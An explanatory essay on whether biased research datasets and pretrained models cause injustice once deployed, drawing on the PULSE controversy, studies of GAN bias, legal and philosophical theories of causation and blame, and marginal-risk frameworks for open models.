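# Do biased research datasets and pretrained models cause injustice in deployed AI systems?

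## The dispute over research bias and the terms needed to follow it

Most AI systems partly use components their builders did not make. A company developing software to rank job applicants or match faces will often start with a dataset or pretrained model that researchers elsewhere have published. Both are research artefacts, whether their makers work at a university or a company. Everything up to an artefact's release is upstream, and everything others later do with it is downstream. Many artefacts contain social biases. A set of photographs may include few dark-skinned faces, for example, and a language model may link certain jobs to men. Some researchers hold that publishing biased artefacts leads to unfair treatment of real people. Others mostly blame later engineering decisions and how organisations use the finished product.

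### The PULSE episode

The disagreement reached a wide public in June 2020, through a program that sharpens photographs. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) had described a way to turn a face of 16 by 16 pixels into a portrait of 1,024 by 1,024. A picture that small does not contain the missing detail, so no program can recover it. PULSE instead searches the faces that another model, StyleGAN, can generate for one that matches the input when shrunk to the same size. Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA had built StyleGAN and trained it on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Many different faces shrink to the same few pixels, so the method always involves a choice among them.

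On 19 June a programmer outside the Duke University group that wrote PULSE announced an easy-to-use online version. Vice's *This Image of a White Barack Obama Is AI's Racial Bias Problem* identified it as Face Depixelizer. The next day a Twitter user gave it a blurred but recognisable image of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man. Robert Osazuwa Ness, a machine learning engineer, then got similar results with images of Kamala Harris and the actress Lucy Liu, according to The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room*.

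Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, wrote that "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." He said that FFHQ consists mostly of white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. He added that bias has far worse consequences in a deployed product than in an academic paper, and that engineers, more than researchers, need to take care. Andrey Kurenkov collected these posts and the replies in *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (The Gradient, 2020).

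Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." The exchange turned personal and ended with LeCun leaving Twitter. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* gives a fuller chronology. Gebru had explained her reasoning in a conference tutorial that month. According to VentureBeat, she argued that fairness concerns society as well as datasets and mathematics, and that engineers and scientists cannot leave the social part to others.

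In a later thread, LeCun listed five sources of bias: the data, the features (the properties of the input that a system uses), the architecture of the model, the objective that training optimises, and the way people deploy the result. He claimed only that the bias in this case came from the data, and that data had become the main source in most modern systems. The two camps therefore agreed on the possible causes but disagreed about how much each one mattered and who should act.

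The replies were sharper on the second point than on the first. Several researchers told LeCun that their field releases models for others to embed as they please, and that engineers take their methods from research papers. In The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't)* (2020), Deborah Raji, who works on AI accountability, said that research sets the norms for engineering, especially at a laboratory like LeCun's, which regularly seeks to turn its research into products. LeCun replied that he had never denied that research plays a role in setting norms. David Ha of Google objected that progress measured on biased benchmarks builds the bias into the methods themselves, so it is too late to tell engineers to retrain on better data. One commenter in The Gradient's collection defended the researchers, pointing out that they need the old, flawed datasets to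 compare new results with earlier ones, and cannot answer for every later use as long as they note the flaw.

### How much of it was the data

This part of the dispute can be tested, and the results partly support LeCun. Menon and colleagues added a section on bias to their paper. They moved the boundaries of the search and restarted it from many random points, but neither change seemed to make a difference. They also checked whether PULSE failed more often on some groups, using 100 photographs per group. It found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino faces, so it did not work only for white people. (These figures measure how often PULSE found any match. The Batch mistook them for accuracy "with respect to race" after retraining, but no model had been retrained.) The group concluded that the skew came from StyleGAN. The artist Mario Klingemann disagreed,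 telling The Verge that he had produced more varied faces from the same StyleGAN model by searching it differently.

Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) came close to running LeCun's Senegal experiment in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*. (StyleGAN is a GAN, or generative adversarial network, a type of image generator.) Paid annotators judged a sample of 1,000 FFHQ portraits to be 69% white and 4% Black. The researchers then trained generators on sets that were 80% Black and 20% white, half and half, and 20% Black and 80% white. Each generator reproduced the mix of its training set, within the margin of error, so the majority changed with the data, as LeCun had said.

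They also tested the effect of truncation, a setting developers often use to make generated images look cleaner by keeping them close to the average face. The data had already made Black faces rare in the FFHQ generator's output, and a middling level of truncation reduced their share from 4% to zero.

In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) tested PULSE on images of cats and dogs instead of people. When the generator was trained on 80% dogs, PULSE turned 80% of the cats into dogs but only 2% of the dogs into cats. When the generator was trained on 80% cats, the errors reversed.

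A little arithmetic explains why a method that aims for the likeliest answer behaves like this. Suppose that 80% of the animals are dogs, and that a blurred picture looks like a cat, but only to the extent that a cat is twice as likely as a dog to produce it. The probability that the animal is a dog is then

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) = 0.8 / 1.2 = 2/3.

Dog is still the more likely answer. If no picture ever favours cats by more than two to one, a program that always picks the more likely animal will never output a cat, and an 80% majority of dogs becomes 100%. Jalal and colleagues proposed drawing the answer at random in proportion to its probability, which in this example gives a cat one time in three. The program then turns about as many cats into dogs as dogs into cats, but because there are four dogs to every cat, each cat is still four times as likely to be mistaken. Jalal and colleagues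 also proved that if one group is a majority and the blurred pictures can confuse it with the others, no method can both preserve the overall mix and give every group the same error rate, so somebody has to choose between the two.

LeCun was therefore right about where the skew began, but his explanation accounts much less well for its size. Obama, Harris and Liu all came out white, and a search that settles on common faces explains much of that. A training set that is about two-thirds white would not produce that result by itself. Menon and colleagues wrote that StyleGAN's bias extends to any downstream application of it, which is too simple if it means that the application does not affect how much bias its users encounter.

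Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical essay written in 2022 partly about this exchange, distinguishes where bias sits in a system from who is responsible for it, which both sides tended to conflate. Finding a skew in a dataset does not show that the people who gathered the data were careless, nor does it excuse the people who built on it. The Duke group had evaluated PULSE on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, almost 90% of them white, because it was the accepted benchmark in the field. The group now admits in its paper that such a benchmark can leave bias unnoticed, which is close to Ha's complaint. Raji called the failure to test on people of colour negligence. Stinson, following the philosopher Heather Douglas, uses "negligence" for being unaware of a risk one ought to have known about, and "recklessness" for knowingly creating an unreasonable risk.

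The argument continued after the episode. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, called it a myth that a model merely reflects its dataset, and Zhao (2026), in *Is algorithmic bias a data problem?*, still treats that assumption as common enough to need refuting. People also still disagree about the duty to correct bias. In the interviews for *Practical, epistemic and normative implications of algorithmic bias in healthcare artificial intelligence*, some developers and entrepreneurs reasoned that they had no obligation to correct bias they had not intended, while other experts wanted action but disagreed about who should take it.

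### How people build and reuse models

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs or sentences, often with labels people have attached. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training gradually adjusts the weights so that the outputs score better on the objective, a measure the developer has chosen. A common objective is average accuracy. As Stinson points out, choosing it already favours whichever group supplies most of the examples.

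Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers often start with a pretrained model, which someone else has trained on broad data for others to adapt. Fine-tuning means training that model further on examples of one's own task, which changes its weights. A hospital might fine-tune a general image model on X-rays. Prompting steers the model through instructions or examples in its input, without changing its weights. Developers use post-training to turn a raw language model into a usable assistant by training it further on sample answers and on judgements of which answers are better. A company that builds on a commercial chatbot usually gets a model that has already been post-trained and adds its own prompts.

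PULSE searched StyleGAN's outputs without changing the model. Researchers use the term "bias transfer" when an upstream bias persists in a model after adaptation. Experiments are needed to determine how much bias transfers.

### Three meanings of "bias"

The 2026 article *Five views on the foundations of data science* suggests that "bias" may have become "the most useless word in data science", since it covers everything from harmless statistical patterns to racism. Three of its meanings matter most for research artefacts, and an argument that switches between them does not support its conclusion.

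A dataset is unrepresentative when its make-up differs from that of the people the system will be used on. FFHQ, which is 4% Black, is unrepresentative for a tool that anyone in the world can try. But a representative dataset does not guarantee equal treatment. The Verge gave the example of a face dataset that matched the population of the United Kingdom. It would be mostly white, and a system trained on it would probably work better on white faces.

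A stereotyped association is a link in the model between a group and a trait or role. *A survey of AI ethics in business literature* repeats a well-known example: Google's translation software translated a gender-neutral Turkish pronoun as male for an entrepreneurial person and female for a lazy one. Researchers call such links intrinsic bias when they measure them in the pretrained model itself.

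A system has unequal error rates when it is wrong more often for one group than for another. The Gender Shades project, which Gebru ran with Joy Buolamwini, found commercial face-analysis software less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Researchers call such differences in performance extrinsic bias when they are measured in an adapted model performing a task.

The first can produce the third. *Deep social neuroscience* describes a system that learns to tell happy faces from sad ones. Its training set may hold equal numbers of each, but if most of the faces belong to white people, the system will probably read Black people's expressions less well. A system can also produce unfair results from complete data. When the UK cancelled its final school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, officials used a model to adjust teachers' grades. Stinson notes that the data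 covered every school's past results. But the model tied pupils too closely to their school's record, so pupils at a school where no one had ever earned the top grade could not receive it.

### Harm, disparity and injustice

An allocative harm occurs when a system's output leads someone to deny a person a good or an opportunity, such as a job, a loan or their liberty. In January 2020, for example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for theft after face recognition software misidentified him. A representational harm occurs when a depiction itself demeans or erases a group. The white Obama picture is an example because a program that replaces Black faces with white ones erases Black people, even though nobody lost a job or a loan over the picture.

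LeCun's contrast between a paper and a product applies to allocative harm, such as the refusal of a loan, because that harm requires a deployer, the organisation that uses a system on real people. It applies less well to representational harm, which requires only an audience. In this case, a free demonstration was enough to cause representational harm within a day.

A disparity is a measured difference between groups in errors, treatment or outcomes. An injustice is a disparity or a treatment that wrongs the people affected, so calling something an injustice takes a moral or legal judgement as well as a measurement. Papers differ on whether "bias" includes that judgement. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, adopts a definition of algorithmic bias that contains the words "without a justified reason", so anyone who finds bias in that sense has also made a judgement.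 *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, on global health, treats bias as a statistical fact that people then judge by ethical or legal principles. The second usage is easier to work with because it lets people agree on a number while still disagreeing about what it means.

Stinson gives a good example that involves no machine learning. In US census data, 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, against 0.75% of white people, so alphabetical order partly sorts people by race. Stinson once supervised a university exam in the hall for the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about 80 students whose names began with Z were Asian. The hall had the same desks, light and paper as the others, and nobody was disadvantaged by sitting there. In the 2020–21 school year, Toronto-area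 school boards also used alphabetical order to assign children to online classes, then could not hire teachers fast enough. Classes at the end of the alphabet were delayed, and children with Z surnames, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. The sorting was just as lopsided in the exam hall, but only the school boards' sorting made anyone miss class time.

A system can also be unjust without producing any disparity. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, discusses COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black people as high risk almost twice as often as white people. Narayanan asks whether the tool would have been just without that gap. It might not have been, since there is a long-standing objection to jailing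 people for crimes they have not committed yet. Andrew Ng, writing in The Batch, imagined a lender that sets interest rates on payday loans with perfectly unbiased data and a perfectly fair model. Such loans can carry 459% interest in California, and Black Americans use them disproportionately, so the product would still hurt them most. Narayanan regards fairness metrics as diagnostics at best. A bad result is a reason to examine the whole decision process, but that process can still be unjust when the result is good.

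### From release to outcome

Several steps usually separate an artefact from an injured person. In face recognition, for example, a laboratory publishes a set of face photographs (release). A software firm downloads the set, or a model trained on it (adoption). The firm fine-tunes the model on its own pictures (adaptation) and decides how close a match must be before a name appears on the screen (product design). A police officer sees the name and decides whether to seek an arrest (human decision). The person named may then spend a night in a cell (outcome).

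At each step, the people in charge can reduce the bias they receive, increase it, or add a bias that was not in the artefact. The Obama picture came about through a shorter route, from FFHQ to StyleGAN to PULSE to a stranger's web demonstration, and did harm without any official making a decision. When the route is longer, the existence of a biased dataset and a wronged person does not show that the dataset caused the wrong. Whether it did depends on what would have happened without the release.

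## What it would mean for a release to cause an injustice

To say that a release caused an injustice is to say that it made a difference compared with some alternative. People who blame a biased dataset for unfair treatment usually don't describe that alternative. In the PULSE argument, LeCun compared FFHQ with a different set of photographs, taken in Senegal. The commenter who thought researchers had done enough if they noted a dataset's flaws was comparing a release without a warning to a release with one. Neither considered what would have happened if nobody had published FFHQ.

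### Three comparisons

Let G stand for the expected outcome gap between two groups: the rate at which members of one group suffer some bad outcome, such as a wrongful rejection, minus the rate for the other. The gap is an expected one because nobody knows at the time of release who will adopt the artefact or what they will do with it. The effect of release is then a subtraction, and the second term can be any of three things:

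- effect against no release = G(biased artefact) − G(no artefact)
- effect against a better version = G(biased artefact) − G(less biased artefact)
- effect against a guarded release = G(biased artefact) − G(same artefact with warnings or limits)

A positive result means that the release widened the gap.

The three answers can conflict, as in this invented example. Suppose employers use a screening tool that wrongly rejects 12% of qualified women and 6% of qualified men, a gap of 6 points. A laboratory then publishes a language model, every employer switches to it, and the rates fall to 8% and 4%, a gap of 4 points. With a less biased version of the model, the rates would have been 5% and 4%, a gap of 1 point.

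| What would have happened instead | Gap in that case (points) | Effect of the release (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No release, so employers keep the old tool | 6 | −2 |
| Release of a less biased version | 1 | +3 |
| Release with a warning, and half the employers go back to the old tool | 5 | −1 |
| Release with a warning, and employers test and correct the model | 2 | +2 |

So the release narrowed the gap by two points compared with no release, but widened it by three compared with what the laboratory could have published. A ministry considering a ban needs the first comparison, and a laboratory deciding whether to collect data for another month needs the second. A warning affects the gap only through what its readers do in response.

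G also doesn't show the error rates behind the gap. A tool that wrongly rejects 30% of people in every group has a gap of zero. G doesn't show which people are harmed, either. Two face-matching models may have the same gap but misidentify different people, so replacing one with the other could leave G unchanged but cause a different innocent person to be jailed.

It matters whether a causal claim concerns a group or a single case. In *Causation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1973) confined his theory to single cases, partly because general causal claims are ambiguous. "Biased datasets cause injustice" might mean that some biased datasets have caused injustice, that all of them do, or that every injustice of a certain kind is caused by a biased dataset. The first claim is far easier to establish than the others.

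### But-for causation

For single cases, lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which one thing caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Lewis traces the idea to David Hume, who in the eighteenth century conflated it with a different definition of cause. The test works well when an outcome could come about in only one way. In *Causation*, a survey of the concept in law and philosophy, Wright and Puppe (2016) show how the test fails when there is more than one.

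In a standard example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The house would have burned without the first fire, and also without the second, so neither was a cause under the but-for test. The test gives the same result if the first fire destroys the house before the second arrives.

Substitution between AI models is a close parallel to the late fire. Suppose a vendor builds face-matching software on model A, a police force uses it, and officers arrest the wrong man. Had A never appeared, the vendor would have built on model B, which learned from similar photographs and would have produced the same false match. The arrest would have happened without A, so A fails the test. B also fails, because nobody installed it. By this test, neither model caused the arrest, even though the man was arrested because of a biased model.

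Joint causation raises another problem. A developer might merge three published face datasets that all have too few dark-skinned faces, when any two of them would have skewed the model enough to produce the false match. Removing any one dataset would not have prevented the match, so none of the three counts as a cause. Wright and Puppe describe the same structure in pollution cases, where three parties each discharge an equal amount and two discharges would have been enough to cause the injury. They add that cases with more causes than necessary are not rare.

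Lewis dealt with substitution by counting one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependence links them, even when the second would have occurred anyway. The arrest depended on the match that appeared on the screen, and that match depended on model A, so A caused the arrest. No such chain starts from B. But Lewis declined to rule on cases where two events have an equal claim to be the cause, because he had no firm opinions about them. Wright and Puppe reply that almost everyone else has firm opinions about such cases, and they call both fires causes.

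### The NESS test

The usual fix is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. The legal scholars Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré used the idea in 1959, and Wright developed and named it in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985).

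In the arrest case, one sufficient set contains model A, the vendor's settings, the photograph that officers entered and their decision to act on the result. Without A, the rest of that set would not have produced the match, so A is a cause. B is not a cause, because nobody had installed it and so no set containing it was complete. In the case of the three merged datasets, any two suffice together with the other conditions, but one alone does not. Each dataset is needed in the pairs it belongs to, so all three are causes.

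The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the test relies on a notion of sufficiency that nobody has properly defined. In an example he takes from Wright, Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and drinking look sufficient for death, which would make Claire a cause. Wright answered that the set of conditions must also include that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern doubts that this helps and wonders where such additions would stop, since one could equally add that she had no immunity and received no antidote.

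Halpern and Judea Pearl, also a computer scientist, prefer to describe a situation with a set of variables and an equation for each that fixes how it depends on the others. To find out what a variable does, they set its value by hand, leave the other equations unchanged and recompute the outcome. On their definition, a variable can be a cause even if changing it alone would not change the outcome, as long as the outcome would depend on it after certain permitted changes to other variables. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) uses similar equations to give Wright's test the formal definition of sufficiency it had lacked.

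A drawback of this precision is that the answer depends on which options the analyst includes in the model. Halpern discusses two defendants who discharge 15 and 13 units of effluent when 14 are enough to cause injury. The second defendant was a cause if the first could have discharged any amount, such as 4 units, but not if the first could only have discharged everything or nothing. Halpern regards this dependence as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model best describes the world. For research artefacts, that means asking what the laboratory and the deployer could realistically have done instead.

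The but-for comparison and the NESS test suit different purposes. Explaining how a particular man came to be arrested requires something like NESS, because model A belongs in the explanation whether or not B was available to replace it. The but-for comparison suits the decision whether to publish A, because it considers what publication will change. If every vendor really would switch to an equally biased B, withholding A changes nothing.

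### Substitution as marginal risk

In AI policy, the term for the difference a release makes is "marginal risk". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, as the risk it adds beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk, and notes that a release may lower a risk as well as raise it.

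Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own two worked cases, they judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools for this. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open models can be fine-tuned to depict a specific person and are much easier for non-experts to use than Photoshop.

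Most of the framework also applies to bias, although it covers deliberate misuse and biased outcomes can occur without anyone intending them. The "existing risk" is the bias of whatever deployers use now, including their human staff, and the existing defences include discrimination law and testing before purchase. Kapoor and colleagues also allow comparison with hypothetical baselines, such as access through a company's servers instead of a download, which is a version of the guarded release above.

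Substitution is seldom complete, and its effect is easy to calculate once one knows what the adopters would otherwise have done. Suppose that a free artefact gives every deployer that adopts it a gap of 4 points. Of the adopters, 70% would have used something equally biased, and 30% would have left the decision to staff, whose own gap is 1 point. If all the adopters handle similar numbers of people, the release widens the average gap among them by

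0.7 × (4 − 4) + 0.3 × (4 − 1) = 0.9 points.

The estimate would be 3 points if we ignored substitution and compared everyone with human staff, and zero if we assumed full substitution. The 30% figure is the hard one to find, and such evidence is thin even for misuse, which has had far more attention. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with a baseline, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add over closed ones.

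Some critics object to this idea, or at least to how companies use it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six AI companies refer in their safety policies to risk measured against competitors' models, so a rival's weak precautions may justify weakening one's own. They argue that doing so leaves total risk unchanged only under particular conditions. Accidental harms, such as those from bad health advice, grow with the number of people exposed, so a second product with weak precautions adds to the harm done by the first. Biased errors also add to total harm whenever a release brings in deployers who would otherwise have used no dataset or model.

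The choice of baseline also matters over time. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available. If the baseline includes those models, each new model can look safe while the total danger grows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep", but warns that a fixed historical baseline could hold back careful developers while others proceed with weaker safeguards.

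A reply to the forum post *marginal risk is bs* uses a calculation to show how far individual and collective effects can diverge. The example is about human extinction, but the arithmetic is general. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superhuman AI, and if any of them succeeds, there is a 90% chance of disaster. The total risk is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or 89.28%. With two developers it is 86.4%. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that dropping out alone would reduce the risk by only 2.88 percentage points, even though all three dropping out would eliminate the full 89.28%. *marginal risk is bs* itself makes a moral argument, that "everyone else is doing it" is rarely an acceptable excuse for endangering lives.

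A single laboratory can still use marginal risk to judge what its own release will change, but these objections show that it is the wrong measure for a rule that binds every laboratory. If ten laboratories publish interchangeable biased face datasets, each release may have almost no effect on its own, while a common standard for all ten may have a large effect.

### Why shares of blame do not add up

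Even when nothing else would have taken its place, a release rarely causes an injustice on its own. A face-matching system, for example, could have two faults. The model may be biased against one group, and the threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match, may be too low. Police forces and vendors choose such thresholds. Suppose the false match rates for that group are as follows, and the rate for everyone else is always 0.1%.

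| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased model | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Biased model | 0.1% | 5% |

The gap between the groups is 4.9 points when both the model and the threshold are faulty, and zero otherwise. Either replacing the model or raising the threshold therefore removes the whole gap. If we attribute to each fault the amount that fixing it would remove, the shares add up to 200%, so we can't use this method to work out how much of the gap is due to the model.

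If the faults are added one at a time, how much each contributes depends on the order. Whichever of the biased model and the low threshold is added to a sound system first adds nothing, and the other then adds 4.9 points. Averaging the two orders gives each fault 2.45 points, but that is an accounting convention. If officers must also act on the match before anyone suffers, there are three necessary conditions, and the model's share of the harm drops from a half to a third even though the model has not changed.

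Halpern's measure of responsibility avoids the problem because it does not divide responsibility into shares. *Responsibility and Blame*, which he wrote with Hana Chockler, sets out the measure in full. It gives a cause the value 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other votes must change before any one voter becomes decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. The biased model and the low threshold are like those six voters, in that each has a responsibility of 1 and the values need not add up to 1. Halpern calls the definition naive and discusses several variants.

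The table supports a conditional claim: the model's bias adds 4.9 points with a low threshold and none with a high one. The effect of releasing the model therefore depends on which thresholds deployers set. If 20% of deployers set a low threshold, and all deployers handle similar numbers of people, the average effect compared with an unbiased version is 0.2 × 4.9, or 0.98 points. If a manufacturer changes its default setting years after release and the 20% becomes 60%, the effect triples to 2.94 points, even though the laboratory has done nothing.

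A percentage can show how many of the people falsely matched when both faults are present would have avoided a false match if one fault were fixed. With an unbiased model, 98% of them (4.9 out of every 5) would have avoided it, assuming that the better model never creates a false match the worse one would have avoided. By the same reasoning, 98% would have avoided it with a higher threshold. A lawyer could use either figure in court, but the two together do not divide the blame between the laboratory and the police.

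### Multiplying along the chain

It is tempting to estimate the effect of a release by following it step by step and multiplying. Suppose that 30% of deployers adopt a biased artefact, 40% of its bias survives adaptation, 50% of what is left survives product design, and people act on 50% of the resulting outputs. Then

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03,

and 3% of the original bias reaches the people on whom deployers use their systems. An artefact with a 10-point gap would produce an average gap of 0.3 points. The average already conceals something, since people dealing with an adopter face a gap of 1 point and everyone else faces none from this source.

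A calculation like this is a useful reminder that four steps can together remove most of a bias even if each removes only a moderate share. But it is valid only under assumptions that will often be false.

One is that the steps are unrelated. The 40% that survives adaptation might be an average of 80% at careless firms and nothing at careful ones, with equal numbers of each. Suppose also that the careless firms let everything through in product design and act on every output, while the careful firms stop everything at both steps. All the averages are as before, but now the answer is

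0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.12,

four times as much. If instead the firms that are careless about adaptation are the ones that are careful about design, nothing gets through at all. The same four averages are compatible with 12% and with zero.

The calculation also assumes that bias is a single quantity and that each step passes on part of it, but a step can amplify bias, as truncation did to the FFHQ generator, or introduce bias that the artefact never had. For example, if officers act on 70% of matches for one group and 30% for another, a gap appears even when the false matches are equal. Bias also has no common unit across the steps. Researchers may measure it upstream as a stereotyped association, then as a difference in error rates, and finally as a difference in arrests, and a 60% fall in the first need not produce a 60% fall in the others. In the threshold example above, the harm either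 disappears completely or remains in full.

The causal chain can also form a loop, if arrests enter a database that someone later uses for training. Halpern restricts his analysis to models without such loops, partly to keep the exposition simple, and says that one can often remove a loop by choosing the variables differently. Here that would mean treating the 2024 and 2026 datasets as separate variables and following the bias through each round.

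Finally, the 3% covers only one route and does not account for what would have happened without the release. If two-thirds of the adopters would otherwise have used an equally biased artefact, and the other third nothing biased, the release accounts for about 1%. The 3% could also be too low, because an artefact can influence firms that never download it. Raji argues that research sets the norms for engineering, and the adoption rate does not capture that influence.

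### Causation and blame

Even if someone established that a release caused an unjust arrest, the people who published the dataset or model might bear little blame. Wright and Puppe complain that lawyers have long used the word "cause" both for whether an act contributed to a harm and for whether the person who acted is responsible for it. They welcome the American Law Institute's decision to separate "factual causation" from "scope of liability" in its latest summary of the law of civil wrongs.

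Part of the second question is what the publishers could have foreseen. Halpern gives the example of a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor caused the death, but the degree of blame depends on what the doctor knew about side effects or, in many legal arguments, should have known. The degree of blame is the average of the responsibility a person would bear in each situation considered possible, weighted by the probability of that situation. A laboratory that reasonably thinks there is a 20% chance of its biased model ending up behind a low threshold, and no chance of harm otherwise, has a degree of blame of 0.2. If published documentation showed that most systems ship with low thresholds, the laboratory should have put the chance much higher. Stinson's distinction between negligence and recklessness also depends on what someone knew or should have known.

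Someone can also be to blame for a harm they did not cause. Halpern imagines ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner. One has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. Only that marksman causes the prisoner's death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Laboratories that publish equally biased artefacts without checking them are in a similar position, even if police use only one of the artefacts.

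Other people's choices also matter. Halpern recalls an old legal example in which Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob sets it alight with a cigarette. The law traditionally treats Anne's spill as a cause of the fire if Bob dropped the cigarette carelessly, but not if he threw it in on purpose. Wright and Puppe would call the spill a cause in the basic sense either way, and treat Bob's malice as a question of responsibility. They describe three usual limits on legal responsibility for an injury: it would almost certainly have happened anyway, it happened only because of some highly unexpected intervention, or it did not come from the risk that made the conduct wrongful. Substitution did not show that model A was not a cause, but it can still be a reason to limit what its makers owe.

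How much the second limit protects a laboratory depends on how others use its model. A vendor who puts a published face-matching model into face-matching software has done nothing unexpected. A police force that ignores a clear warning, or breaks a licence that forbids the use, is closer to Bob. Kapoor and colleagues note, however, that such restrictions are hard to enforce once anyone can download the weights. They also find that it is unclear how responsibility is divided between the developers and users of open models, and that there are no established norms for this. The third limit would apply if a clerk attached the wrong name to a correct match and the police arrested the wrong person. The model's racial skew may have been a good reason not to publish it, but it would not have contributed to the arrest.

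Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, or consider the harm of not releasing. Publication lets outsiders examine a model and find problems that its makers missed, and they note that anyone studying how bias spreads from data to models needs the data. A release that leads to some wrongful rejections may also prevent more than it causes, as in the hiring example, where the rates of wrongful rejection fell for both women and men. That would be a reasonable defence against the charge that the laboratory should have published nothing, but a poor one if the less biased version had been ready and little harder to release, because that version would have brought the benefits too.

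## How research datasets and models get into products

A published dataset or model can influence a product even if the product's builders never use the original. A vendor of face recognition software might train its own system on a published set of photographs, or it might start from a cleaned-up copy of the set, a model that someone else trained on the photographs, or a newer model fine-tuned from that one. Any of these can carry a bias into the product, while the name of the original dataset and any warning from its makers may not be passed along. There is no public register of which products contain which datasets or models, so the evidence comes from partial traces, such as citations, code that loads a model by name, and model files inside phone apps.

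### What became of three face datasets

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, followed three datasets of faces and people after their release. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) was released in 2007 to test whether a program can tell that two photographs show the same person. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of celebrity photographs. DukeMTMC, from Duke University, held video for testing programs that track people across cameras. The researchers listed every derivative they could find, including new datasets made from the originals and models trained on them, and gathered the papers that cited any of these. Peng recorded which data each of 946 sampled papers had used. Fewer than half had used any of the datasets or derivatives, so citation counts are a poor measure of use. The researchers treat their totals as lower bounds because they kept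 finding derivatives missing from their list.

Peng and colleagues identified 41 derivatives. Twenty-one of them enabled a new application. DukeMTMC-ReID, for example, is a cropped version for recognising the same person in different footage, and researchers use it far more than the original. Seven derivatives added labels such as gender, race or "attractiveness". Five cleaned up MS-Celeb-1M, which was known to be full of errors, often discarding many of its images. Peng and colleagues ask whether cleaning removes images of some demographic groups more than others. If it does, a derivative can be more skewed than the original dataset.

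The trained models probably matter most for products. Six families of face recognition model were trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 21 repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offered them ready to use. Microsoft's licence for the dataset allowed only non-commercial research, but only three of the repositories repeated that restriction, and the other 18 offered their models under licences that permit commercial use. It was unclear whether Microsoft's licence covered models trained on the photographs.

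To find out what companies do, Peng and colleagues read online discussions, including 14 posts asking whether models trained on non-commercial datasets could legally be used commercially. One person replied that nearly everyone assumes dataset licences do not bind the models trained on the data, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Representatives of Keras and PyTorch, two popular programming toolkits, thought such use was generally allowed but would not give an official answer. Both toolkits supply models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose terms forbid commercial use. The researchers call this evidence anecdotal, and they did not study which products contain the models.

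Companies used LFW mainly as a benchmark. Of the scores listed on its website, only 3 of the 38 added before 2014 came from commercial systems, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016. Over roughly the same period, the best accuracy rose from 84.5% to 99.9%. In 2019 the website gained a disclaimer that nobody should use LFW to conclude that a program is fit for commercial purposes, partly because the dataset contains too few people from many groups. The team still found four commercial systems whose makers advertised their LFW scores. A vendor whose software scores 99.9% has little reason to check how it performs on people the test leaves out, even if the software was not trained on LFW photographs. Raji and Ha described this kind of influence in the PULSE argument.

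### Use after retraction

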